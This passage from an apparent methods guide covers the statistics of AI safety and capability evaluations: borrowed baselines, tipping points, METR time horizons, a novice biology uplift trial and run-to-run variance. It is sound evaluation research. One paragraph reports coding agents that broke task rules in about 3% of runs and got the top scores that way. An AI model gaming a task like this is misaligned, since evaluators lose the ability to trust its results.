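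Suppose the team had run last year's unprotected assistant on 100 similar cases and found 35 unsafe outcomes. Using those results at full weight would assume that last year's assistant and this year's behave identically. A simple alternative, called a power prior, multiplies the old counts by a discount factor between 0 and 1. At a factor of 0.2, the 35 unsafe and 65 safe outcomes become 7 and 13. This gives the same Beta(7, 13) distribution as before, but others can now examine the data behind it and dispute the discount factor.

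Most of what the FDA says to consider before borrowing data from earlier studies also applies to benchmarks. The FDA asks whether the earlier study had similar patients, treatment and outcomes, whether researchers measured those outcomes in the same way, how recent the data are, and whether standard care has since changed. For the invented team, these become questions about the test cases, the grader and the version of the underlying language model. The FDA also prefers data on individual patients to published summaries, because only individual records allow a thorough check of relevance. The benchmark equivalent is the file with one line per run. Finally, the FDA wants companies to set the rules for including earlier studies before they search for them, and to explain each exclusion, so that nobody can pick the most flattering source. A team that chose the highest of five old results as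 its baseline would bias the comparison in favor of its safeguards before testing them.

Borrowing the difference between two groups from an earlier randomised trial usually requires fewer and more plausible assumptions than borrowing the result of one group alone, because anything unusual about the trial affects both groups. A historical control such as last year's 35% is the result of one group alone, so anything unusual about how it was measured carries over into the comparison.

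Some methods automatically borrow less when new data differ from old. A mixture prior, for example, combines an informative prior with a vague one and shifts weight towards the vague one if the new results look different. The FDA notes that such methods give some protection against a bad prior but require researchers to justify more settings. They can't help the invented team, because they need at least some new data on the baseline, and the team only has results from the protected assistant, which can't conflict with the 35%. Two cancer trials that the FDA describes, GBM AGILE for brain tumours and Precision Promise for pancreatic cancer, have a more defensible design. Each has its own control group, which researchers proposed to supplement with control patients from earlier in the same trial, using a model intended to adjust for changes over time.

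The FDA asks any company that wants to borrow a control group for a strong justification, including whether it could avoid doing so. In medicine, the usual reasons are that a disease is rare or that withholding treatment would be unethical. These reasons seldom apply to a software team, which can switch off the safeguards in a closed test environment and rerun the same 96 cases, probably within a day. An assumed baseline is easier to defend when the older system is no longer available, or when the comparison is with people, who are slow and expensive to test.

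The FDA guidance is a draft for public comment. It isn't binding, even on drug companies, and it has no authority over AI benchmarks. It is useful here because the FDA has spent decades reviewing analyses from companies with a strong financial interest in the result, and a developer reporting on its own product has the same interest.

### The tipping point

A team that cannot measure its baseline can report how low the baseline would have to be to change the conclusion, instead of defending a particular value. Statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis. They often use it in clinical trials to calculate how bad the results of patients who dropped out would have to be to overturn a finding.

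For the invented report, the calculation takes a few lines. The interval for the protected assistant ends at about 28%, so the claim that the safeguards reduce unsafe behaviour needs an unprotected rate above that. The claim that they halve it needs much more:

| Claim | Unprotected rate it needs |
|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour fell, taking 18.75% at face value | Above 18.75% |
| Unsafe behaviour fell, allowing for chance in the 96 runs | Above about 28% |
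| Unsafe behaviour halved, taking 18.75% at face value | At least 37.5% |
| Unsafe behaviour halved, allowing for chance in the 96 runs | Above about 55% |

The team can then compare these values with its prior, Beta(7, 13). The prior puts about a quarter of its probability below 28%, so the safeguards probably reduced unsafe behaviour, but this is far from certain. It puts only about 3% above 55%, so the team has very little basis for claiming that the safeguards halved unsafe behaviour. Readers who know similar assistants can use their own estimates instead. Whatever the baseline turns out to be, the team can accurately report that the safeguards reduced unsafe behaviour if the unprotected assistant's rate on such cases is above 28%, and that nobody has measured this rate.

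The 28% threshold comes from the convention of using 95% intervals, and baselines of 27% and 29% would support the claim almost equally well. It also assumes that the team knows the baseline exactly. If the team measured the baseline by running the unprotected assistant on the 96 cases, that result would have chance error too, and the threshold would be higher. By the formula used earlier for independent runs, the interval around the gap would just exclude zero with 30 unsafe outcomes (31.3%), but not with 29.

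### Multiplying a measured rate by an outside estimate

An assumed or borrowed number can also enter a result by multiplication. Yu and colleagues, who want to keep the word "probability" for estimates that reflect real use, suggest one way to produce such an estimate. A benchmark counts failures in each category as if users made every kind of harmful request equally often, and they don't. The proposed correction is:

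calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

Yu and colleagues copied both inputs to the formula from other work. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), the paper that introduced it, defines the rate as the share of a model's responses that the benchmark's automatic graders scored 1. The prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. Yu and colleagues illustrate the formula with four categories for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The last column below gives the formula's results, recalculated from the printed inputs.

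| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Result by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The results for self-harm and hate follow from the formula, but those for violence and sexual content do not. The printed value for violence is more than seven times the value its inputs give, and the one for sexual content is less than a seventh of the value its inputs give.

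The paper's appendix explains the discrepancy. It applies the formula to 20 models and lists Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates as 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, the reverse of the main-text table. With those rates, the formula gives 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence, matching the appendix. Whoever prepared the main-text table evidently swapped the two categories' refusal rates and results but not their prevalences. A reader who recalculated the results from the printed inputs would therefore still get both rows wrong.

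The main text repeats the error, citing violence and extremism, at about 1.15 in 100 requests, as its example of high exposure. According to the appendix, sexual content is about ten times as frequent a problem. The general argument still holds, because similar refusal rates correspond to very different exposure. But a developer who used the main table to decide which category to work on first would choose the wrong one.

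With the labels corrected, the ranking is fairly robust to errors in the prevalences. Violent requests would have to make up about 7.6% of all requests, nearly ten times the WildChat figure, for violence to overtake sexual content. This use of the tipping-point method supports the claim made by Yu and colleagues, who say that WildChat has sampling biases and that they want to show a qualitative pattern, not estimate risk precisely.

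The individual values are much less reliable. The formula assumes that a model fails on real requests in a category as often as it fails on the benchmark's prompts. *AIR-Bench 2024* uses prompts written to convey clearly harmful intentions. Real requests on the same subject may be milder, vaguer or more craftily worded, so a model might refuse them more or less often. Multiplying by prevalence corrects for how common each kind of request is, but not for how real requests differ from the benchmark's prompts.

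Chance also affects the measured rate, especially when failures are rare. All 20 self-harm refusal rates in the appendix fit whole-number counts out of 90, so Claude 3 Haiku's 0.978 probably represents two failures in 90 responses. A 95% interval for that failure rate runs from about 0.6% to 7.7%, which makes the calibrated frequency uncertain by a factor of more than ten even if the assumed prevalence is correct. Claude 3 Sonnet refused every self-harm prompt, so its calibrated frequency is 0.00000, as it would be however few prompts were tested. A model that failed 3% of the time would still refuse 90 such prompts in a row about one time in 16.

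Yu and colleagues call the prevalences "deployment-side priors", but each is a single number with no range, like the invented team's 35%. They are more open about uncertainty in a second example, which estimates what a chatbot's copyright violations might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiply GPT-4 Turbo's measured failure rate of about 0.6% under a fixed set of attacks by the number of requests per year, the share of requests that are attacks on the model's safeguards, the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit, and a typical damages award of $31,591. The result is about $10,000 a year. They say they could not find the share for copyright attacks alone, so they used the share for all attacks.

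Awards vary so widely that using Yu and colleagues' low or high value changes the estimate to about $100 or $1 million. Using the typical award of $31,591 is also questionable, because the formula requires the average loss and this figure is the centre of the awards on a logarithmic scale. A few very large awards pull the average far above it. If the awards followed a bell curve on that scale, as statisticians usually assume for such data, the average would be about 13 times higher and the estimate would exceed $100,000. Because Yu and colleagues state each factor separately, a reader can find this problem and replace the number.

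## When the baseline is human performance

Some reports compare an AI system with people instead of other software. They assess, for example, whether a model can do work that takes a skilled engineer a day, or whether it helps a beginner do laboratory work that would otherwise be too hard. Testing people is slow and expensive, so many human baselines are estimates.

### Measured, estimated and simulated people

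Suppose the invented team wants to know how often a human assistant would do harm in its 96 test cases. It could measure the rate by paying office workers to handle the same cases and having the same grader mark their actions. It could get an expert estimate by asking the people who wrote the cases how many a careful worker would get wrong. Or it could tell a language model to respond as a busy office worker would, and count the model's mistakes.

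The last figure would be simulated, because no person handled the cases. If the team simulated people with the same language model that runs its assistant, it would partly be comparing the model with itself. To justify using simulated people, the team would first have to check them against real people on similar cases, which would give it some measured data to report instead.

Measured human rates also depend on who the people were and what they had to work with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls for giving a large sample of people the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI system. It proposes a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That suits a comparison with people in general, but safety questions often concern a narrower group, such as professional programmers or novices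 in a laboratory. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wei and colleagues on developers' reports that place a model "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were.

### How human times enter METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely cited measure called the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for a task that the model has an even chance of completing. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

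According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average to complete tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so successful attempts of two and eight hours give a time of four hours. If it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

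Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates success to human time. The formula, which METR (2026) set out in a March note on its modelling assumptions, is equivalent to:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1, the odds of success are 4 to 1 (80%) on a 30-minute task and 1 to 4 (20%) on an eight-hour task. Since only the ratio of h to t matters, doubling every human time would double every model's horizon, even with the same model results.

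In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only 5 of the 31 had measured human times, compared with 6 of the 14 before. The share with measured times therefore fell from 43% to 16% among the tasks that matter most for the strongest models.

Adding more long tasks also made the results look more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. METR's intervals account for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's attempts, but not for error in the human times. Adding a task can therefore narrow the interval even if the human time for that task is a guess.

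Cost explains most of the missing measurements. One of the method's main authors wrote in a January post on its limits (METR, 2026) that building tasks and timing people are both "super expensive", and that the team had done the least work it could to reach a sufficiently robust result. If the stated lengths are right, one attempt at each of the 31 long tasks would take professionals at least 248 hours, and failed attempts don't count towards METR's averages. By comparison, the roughly 1,000 runs needed to evaluate an AI model should in theory take about a day.

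### What errors in the human times would do

An error that affects every task equally would change all the horizons by the same factor and leave their growth rate unchanged. Errors confined to the long tasks are more serious because they change the growth rate. Suppose one model has a horizon of one hour, and another, released a year later, has a horizon of four hours. The horizon has doubled twice in a year, or once every six months. If the long tasks take half as long as assumed, the second model's horizon is about two hours, and the doubling time is a year.

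Such an error matters much less over METR's full series. The tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or roughly 13 doublings, so a twofold error at the top amounts to one doubling in 13. For this reason, the METR author considers the long-run trend of a doubling every six to seven months well supported. But he reports a colleague's warning that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured times. The same concern applies to METR's January estimate that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

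In the March note, METR estimates how large the errors are. It compared different people's times on the same task, and compared earlier estimates with measured times where it had both. About 80% of individual human attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four. By METR's figures, an expert's estimate is about as informative as half of one timed attempt. METR could only check estimates for tasks that someone had finished, so its estimates for tasks that people attempted but nobody finished may be worse.

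Even if the estimates are right on average, random errors can inflate the horizons of the best models. Very long tasks are rare in METR's set, so a task listed at 16 hours is more likely to be a shorter task that was overestimated than a longer one that was underestimated. A model that completes it gets credit for 16 hours of work, when the true figure might be six.

To estimate this effect, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times with no error. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top model by this measure in March 2026, the correction reduced the horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on these numbers because the extrapolation goes beyond the data. When it added about as much error as the times already contained, the horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled.

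An outside reanalysis examined other errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, included people's failed attempts, which METR ignores. An eight-hour attempt that fails suggests that the task takes longer than eight hours, so this raised the horizons. The table compares the results with METR's own:

| Change to the human times | Effect on time horizons | Source |
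|---|---|---|
| Cap every task at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | METR |
| Correct for random error | About 30% lower for the strongest models, but possibly 0–60% | METR |
| Include failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
| Shift all times by the typical spread between people | 2.3 times higher or lower | ErnestScribbler |

The corrections go in both directions, so it is unclear whether the published horizons are too high or too low. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, which supports METR's claim that the trend is more robust than the individual horizons. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but the wider intervals do not account for an error shared by many tasks. If METR had used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, for example, the doubling time could have been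 different, and ErnestScribbler had no data to test this. The analysis is a single author's blog post, with code written almost entirely by AI.

METR has since moved to longer tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has an appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update added tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. The article also describes METR's method as using tasks that humans had completed and scoring difficulty by how long they took, but most of the long tasks in January did not fit that description. Readers can easily mistake an estimated human time for a measured one, even when METR has published the distinction.

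Even accurate human times would be an imperfect scale, because tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. A model's horizon could therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

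The UK government's AI Security Institute also uses an estimated human time of 20 hours for one of its hacking tests, a simulated network that takes 32 steps to attack. If this estimate is about as uncertain as METR's, the real time is probably between 5 and 80 hours. The estimate matters only when someone converts the steps a model completes into hours of human work, because the institute can count those steps without it.

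### A measured control group

A central question about biological weapons is how much language models help people who lack the skills to make them. Testing this directly would mean letting beginners try to make something dangerous, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used harmless stand-ins. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

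The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed all three (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 in the language-model group (5.2%). The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The researchers had planned for much higher rates of 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with language models. They calculated the 18.8% from assumed success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% on the three tasks, based on pilot simulations, and some correlation between the first and third. The assumption for growing cells was close to the measured 55.3%, but the other two tasks were much harder for novices than expected. In a separate study, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had forecast rates of 12% and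 27%.

A standard 95% interval for the internet group's rate runs from about 3% to 15%, which includes the forecasters' 12% but not the planned 18.8%. The language-model group's interval is about 2% to 13%, so the forecast and the planning assumption for that group were both far too high.

If the researchers had tested only the language-model group and compared its 5.2% result with their assumed baseline of 18.8%, they could have wrongly concluded that language models make novices much worse at laboratory work. The result would have looked like a fall of nearly three quarters, and chance alone would produce one that low only about once in 2,000 trials. The control group showed that the tasks were harder than expected for everyone.

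The low control rate also reduced the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. At the planned success rates, about 14 people in the internet group and 31 in the language-model group would have succeeded. If language models had the same relative effect but only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, the expected counts would be 5 and 11. A gap of six people is much more likely to occur by chance than a gap of 17. To detect the same relative effect with the planned 90% power, the trial would have needed about 275 people per group instead of 75.

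After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated its statistical power using the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The language-model group's measured success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't rule out that language models more than doubled novices' chances of finishing, or that they reduced them by three quarters. It does show that few novices in either group completed the sequence under these conditions.

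After seeing the results, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that combined data from all five tasks in the trial and allowed for differences in participants' skill. It estimated that language models would multiply the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of the intervals used so far) from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit happens to match that of the measured ratio, but the two intervals describe different things.

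For the core sequence, the statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32, while the measured ratio was 0.79. The estimate was higher mainly because the model also used results from the separate tasks, and the language-model group did better on four of the five. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Including the separate tasks is reasonable when so few people finish the whole sequence. But the estimate assumes that results on one task help predict results on the others, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. A report that quotes "1.4 times" should call it a model-based estimate and give the measured rates of 5.2% and 6.6% beside it.

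The participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case for newer ones. The study also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the tasks. Anyone who applies these rates to a real attempt to make a dangerous virus is assuming that these differences would not change the rates.

### When an expert estimate is good enough

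The best argument for using estimated human times is that dropping the tasks without measured times would often be worse. In January, METR would have had to drop 26 of its 31 longest tasks, leaving few tasks for testing the strongest models. Even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four can distinguish a task that takes minutes from one that takes days, and that is enough to show a trend when task times vary by a factor of 10,000.

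The biology trial shows the risk of using estimates for finer comparisons. The researchers needed to know whether the control rate was nearer 7% or 19%, and both their pilot work and the outside forecasts were too high. Their planning figure also shows how errors can compound when several guesses are multiplied. If each of three estimated success rates is 1.4 times the true rate, their product is about 2.7 times the true value.

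An estimate is easier to trust when the question is precise. "How long does this take?" could mean the time needed by a leading engineer who knows the code or by a contractor seeing it for the first time. METR's times are closer to the contractor's, and METR says they probably overstate the time an expert would need in everyday work. Several experts should answer separately, before anyone sees the AI system's results, and the report should keep every answer to show how much they disagreed.

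The team should also measure some of the tasks and compare the results with the estimates. METR's factor of four comes from such a comparison, and without it readers could not tell how far to trust the estimates. The sample should include the longest or hardest tasks, where an error is most likely to change the conclusion. One successful attempt at each of ten more eight-hour tasks would have taken about 80 hours, plus the time spent on failed attempts, and would have raised METR's January total of measured tasks from 5 of 31 to 15.

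If measuring even a sample is impracticable, evaluators should explain why and what they used instead, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend. They can then add a tipping-point analysis, which shows how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the conclusion. If a model completes a task estimated to take a human 20 hours, the claim that it can do more than an hour of human work holds unless the estimate is at least 20 times too high, but the claim that it can do more than two working days (16 hours) fails if the estimate is just 25% too high.

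## What one run per test case can and cannot show

The invented safety team measured its 18.8% unsafe rate by running each of its 96 cases once. One run per case is enough to get an unbiased estimate of the assistant's average unsafe rate and a valid interval around it, but not to tell which cases the assistant handles reliably, whether a failure would happen again, or how often someone who tries the same thing five times would get a harmful result.

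### Two sources of variance

Suppose the team draws n cases from a wide population of similar ones and runs each case K times. As before, each case has its own chance p of an unsafe outcome, w is the average of p(1 − p), or the within-case variance, and b is the variance of p between cases. Averaging K independent runs of a case divides its within-case variance by K, but it leaves the differences between cases as they were. The total is:

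variance of the unsafe rate = (b + w/K) / n

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the same formula for the success rates of AI agents. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the part that comes from w "prediction noise" and the part that comes from b "data noise".

With one run per case, the variance is (b + w)/n. If P is the average of p, then w is P minus the average of p², and b is the average of p² minus P². Their sum is P − P², or P(1 − P), so the variance is P(1 − P)/n whatever the split between b and w. For the invented team, the standard error is again 4.0 percentage points.

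A team that ran each case once doesn't need to widen the ordinary confidence interval to allow for the assistant's randomness, but it can't tell from its results how much of the variation comes from that randomness and how much comes from differences between cases.

Rerunning the same cases measures w directly, but not b. A team that runs its benchmark ten times and reports the spread of the ten scores has measured only the prediction noise. That spread would be zero for an assistant that always did the same thing, even if the team had tested it on only five cases.

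### Two systems with the same score

Two systems could both have an unsafe rate of 20%. System A always fails on a fifth of the cases and never on the others, while System B has a 20% chance of failing on any given case in each run.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Within-case variance, w | 0 | 0.16 |
| Between-case variance, b | 0.16 | 0 |
| Expected unsafe rate from one run per case | 20% | 20% |
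| Cases with at least one failure in ten runs | 20% | 89% |
| Standard error, 96 cases, one run each | 4.1 points | 4.1 points |
| Standard error, 96 cases, five runs each | 4.1 points | 1.8 points |

A case of system B stays safe through all ten runs with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which leaves an 89% chance of at least one unsafe run. Running each case five times cuts B's variance to a fifth and its standard error from 4.1 points to 1.8. It doesn't reduce A's standard error, because every extra run of a case gives the same outcome as the first.

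The two systems need different repairs. A developer can study the cases A fails, find what they have in common and fix it. B fails a random selection of cases on any given day, so studying them would not reveal a common cause.

Retesting only the failed cases can make a useless repair look successful. Suppose the invented assistant behaves like B, with an 18.75% chance of an unsafe outcome on every case. The team changes its instructions, which has no effect, and retests only the 18 cases that went wrong. On average, three or four will go wrong again, and the team will conclude that it fixed the other 14 or 15. If it had rerun all 96 cases, it would have found about 18 failures, mostly in cases that had passed the first time.

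A second run of every case is enough to tell A from B. The two runs of a case differ in outcome with probability 2p(1 − p), so they would never differ for system A, but would differ on 32% of cases, or about 31 of 96, for system B. Half the share of cases with differing outcomes is therefore an estimate of w.

Suppose the team ran its 96 cases again and found 18 unsafe outcomes, as before, with 12 of them on cases that were also unsafe in the first run. Six cases would then be unsafe only in the first run and six only in the second, so the outcomes would differ on 12 of 96 cases, or 12.5%. Half of that rate, about 0.06, estimates w, the variance from the assistant's randomness. The total variance, P(1 − P), is about 0.15, so b, the variance from differences between cases, is about 0.09. Randomness would therefore account for about 40% of the variance and differences between cases for about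 60%, though this split is a rough estimate because only 12 cases differed.

### More runs or more cases

With these invented values, the team can compare ways of spending another 96 runs:

| Design | Standard error for the wider population |
|---|---|
| 96 cases, one run each | 4.0 points |
| 96 cases, two runs each | 3.6 points |
| 96 cases, unlimited runs | 3.1 points |
| 192 cases, one run each | 2.8 points |

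Doubling the number of cases reduces the variance more than any amount of repetition. In general, if R is the total number of runs, the variance is b/n + w/R. For a fixed R, this is smallest when n is as large as possible, which means one run per case. So if writing new cases took no effort, a team that wants the rate for the wider population should run each case only once.

New cases cost money because somebody has to write and check them. If a new case costs c times as much as one run, a case with K runs costs as much as c + K runs, and a fixed budget gives the smallest variance when K is about √(c × w/b). For the invented team, w/b is about 0.7. If writing a case costs as much as 20 runs, the best choice is about four runs per case. If it costs as much as two runs, the best choice is one. For system A, the best choice is one run per case whatever a case costs, and for system B it is a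 few cases with as many runs as possible.

If a team only wants the rate on its fixed list of cases, between-case variance doesn't matter. The variance of the estimate is then w/(nK), and the team can reduce it only by running the cases more times. With the invented figures, the standard error for the fixed 96 cases is 2.6 points with one run per case and 1.1 with five.

Repetition also helps more when a team compares two versions of a system on the same cases. A case that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels when the team subtracts one result from the other. The variance of the difference in p between the versions then replaces b in the formula. If that variance is 0.02 and each version has a w of 0.0625, the standard error of the gap on 96 cases is 3.9 points with one run per case for each version and 2.2 with five. *Engineering Reliable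 Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a similar worked example by the statistician Evan Miller, in which more responses per question cut the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

For a single system, the gain can be very small. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Do repetitions matter?*, found that going from one run to three reduced standard errors by only about 5%. By the formula above, this happens when about 15% of the variance is within cases. Even unlimited repetition would then reduce the standard error by no more than 8%:

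| Share of variance within cases | Reduction from three runs per case | Reduction from unlimited runs | Reduction from three times as many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 8% | 42% |
| 41% (the invented team) | 15% | 23% | 42% |
| 100% (system B) | 42% | 100% | 42% |

When a team runs each case several times, counting every run as a new case makes the intervals too narrow, as happened in the coding study described earlier. The error grows with the number of runs per case. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, with success rates drawn evenly from 0% to 100%. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3. Raising the number of runs per task to 100 lowered the incorrect figure further, although the benchmark still had only 20 tasks.

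Evaluators often repeat a test because it has few questions. According to *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a well-known public index, as of autumn 2025, ran a 30-question mathematics test ten times but a general test of over 12,000 questions once. Ten runs give a much steadier score on those 30 questions, but they can't show how the model would do on another 30.

### How far scores move between identical runs

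*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect on coding agents using SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests that decide whether the agent has resolved each one. It combined three language models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results) and two temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model chooses each token, or piece of text). It ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs.

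Within each configuration, the best of the ten scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points above the worst. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% with nothing changed between runs. A researcher who ran it once before and once after a useless modification could have reported a gain of more than three points.

The range between the best and worst of ten runs is about three times the standard deviation, so it exaggerates the typical error. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points. They come from repeated runs of the same 500 tasks, so each is an estimate of √(w/500). With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard deviation would have been 2.1 points if all the variance had been within tasks, as for system B, so roughly half of the variance was within tasks. For Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5%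 with the simpler scaffold, the share was about a quarter. These shares are rough because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but both agents clearly lie between the extremes of A and B.

At temperature 0, a model always chooses the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so in theory its output never varies. In practice, rounding errors depend on how the computer divides up and batches the work, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0, no smaller than at the usual settings. In one example, two runs of the same model were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for a piece of code, looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The other continued with a plan to check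 the source, searched a whole directory and succeeded.

They also calculated how many runs a comparison needs. Each version needs about 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)² runs of the benchmark to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ at the usual 5% significance level, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With their median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of each version, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Their calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed. The invented team has 96 cases and a σ of about 2.6 points, so it would need about five runs of each version to detect a five-point difference on those same cases.

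With very few test cases, one unlucky run can produce an entire result. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on a family of five tasks, and one led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was ahead by 0.300 on one task, which adds 0.06 to an average over five, more than the whole lead. After three runs of each configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. Both configurations scored 0.800 on the unusual task every time, so the earlier gap came from one bad run by the losing configuration. Jarmak limits the conclusion to these five tasks, but the same thing can happen in any safety report based on a single baseline run.

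*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested six pairings of agent and language model on one task, running each pairing 52 times. The agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the result was scored on a million unseen flights. The typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107 on the paper's accuracy scale, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When pairings were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

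Their most safety-relevant result is about cheating. The task's rules allowed agents to train the program only on a certain file and specified how it should process new data. In 10 of the 312 runs (about 3%), the delivered program broke these rules, and those ten runs included the seven highest scores. Someone who ran the task once would almost certainly have seen an agent that followed the rules. Three runs would reveal a violation about 9% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 90 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Running many cases once each can reveal that such behaviour exists, but one safe run of a case is very little evidence that the behaviour doesn't occur in that case.

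### Refusals that change

Coding agents take many steps, so a small difference can grow. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested whether models refuse harmful requests, which is a much shorter task. Larsen gave 876 requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each (the numbers that start a program's random choices). A language model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

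Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. These shares count a request with 19 refusals and one partial answer the same as one that splits evenly, and they grow with the number of runs, so they are not error rates. Some changes were only between refusal and partial help. The average share fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as unsafe, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as safe.

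For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how often a single response's label matched the most common label among all 20 responses, and found that it did 92.5% of the time. When each response was compared only with the five at the same temperature, the match rate was 98.7% under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. An independent check would probably give slightly lower figures, because each single response is also part of the set it is compared with. Larsen concludes that one run per request is enough under greedy decoding, and recommends three at low temperature and more at higher ones.

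That advice suits a team that wants the usual label for each request, but it can mislead a team that wants an unsafe rate. One run per case gives an unbiased average, because a request with a 20% chance of compliance would count as unsafe in 20% of repeated runs of the benchmark. Taking the most common label discards the less common outcomes. System B's true unsafe rate is 20%, but a majority vote over three runs would mark about 10% of cases unsafe, and a vote over five runs about 6%. With enough runs, B would appear perfectly safe. Teams that repeat their cases should average the outcomes and keep the individual results.

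Greedy decoding also reduces the need for repeated runs in only some tests. Whether a model refuses usually depends on the opening of a single reply, where rounding errors have little time to change the output. But the coding agents in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues varied as much at temperature 0 as at their normal settings. Changing the temperature changes the system being tested. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview resolved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. If a company runs its assistant at temperature 1.0, a test at temperature 0 gives a steadier estimate, but the rate it estimates differs from the one users will encounter.

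Larsen's models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, the requests are undisguised, and much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text. The percentages may therefore be quite different for a large assistant, but a team can measure its own by running each case twice.

### Model randomness and grader disagreement
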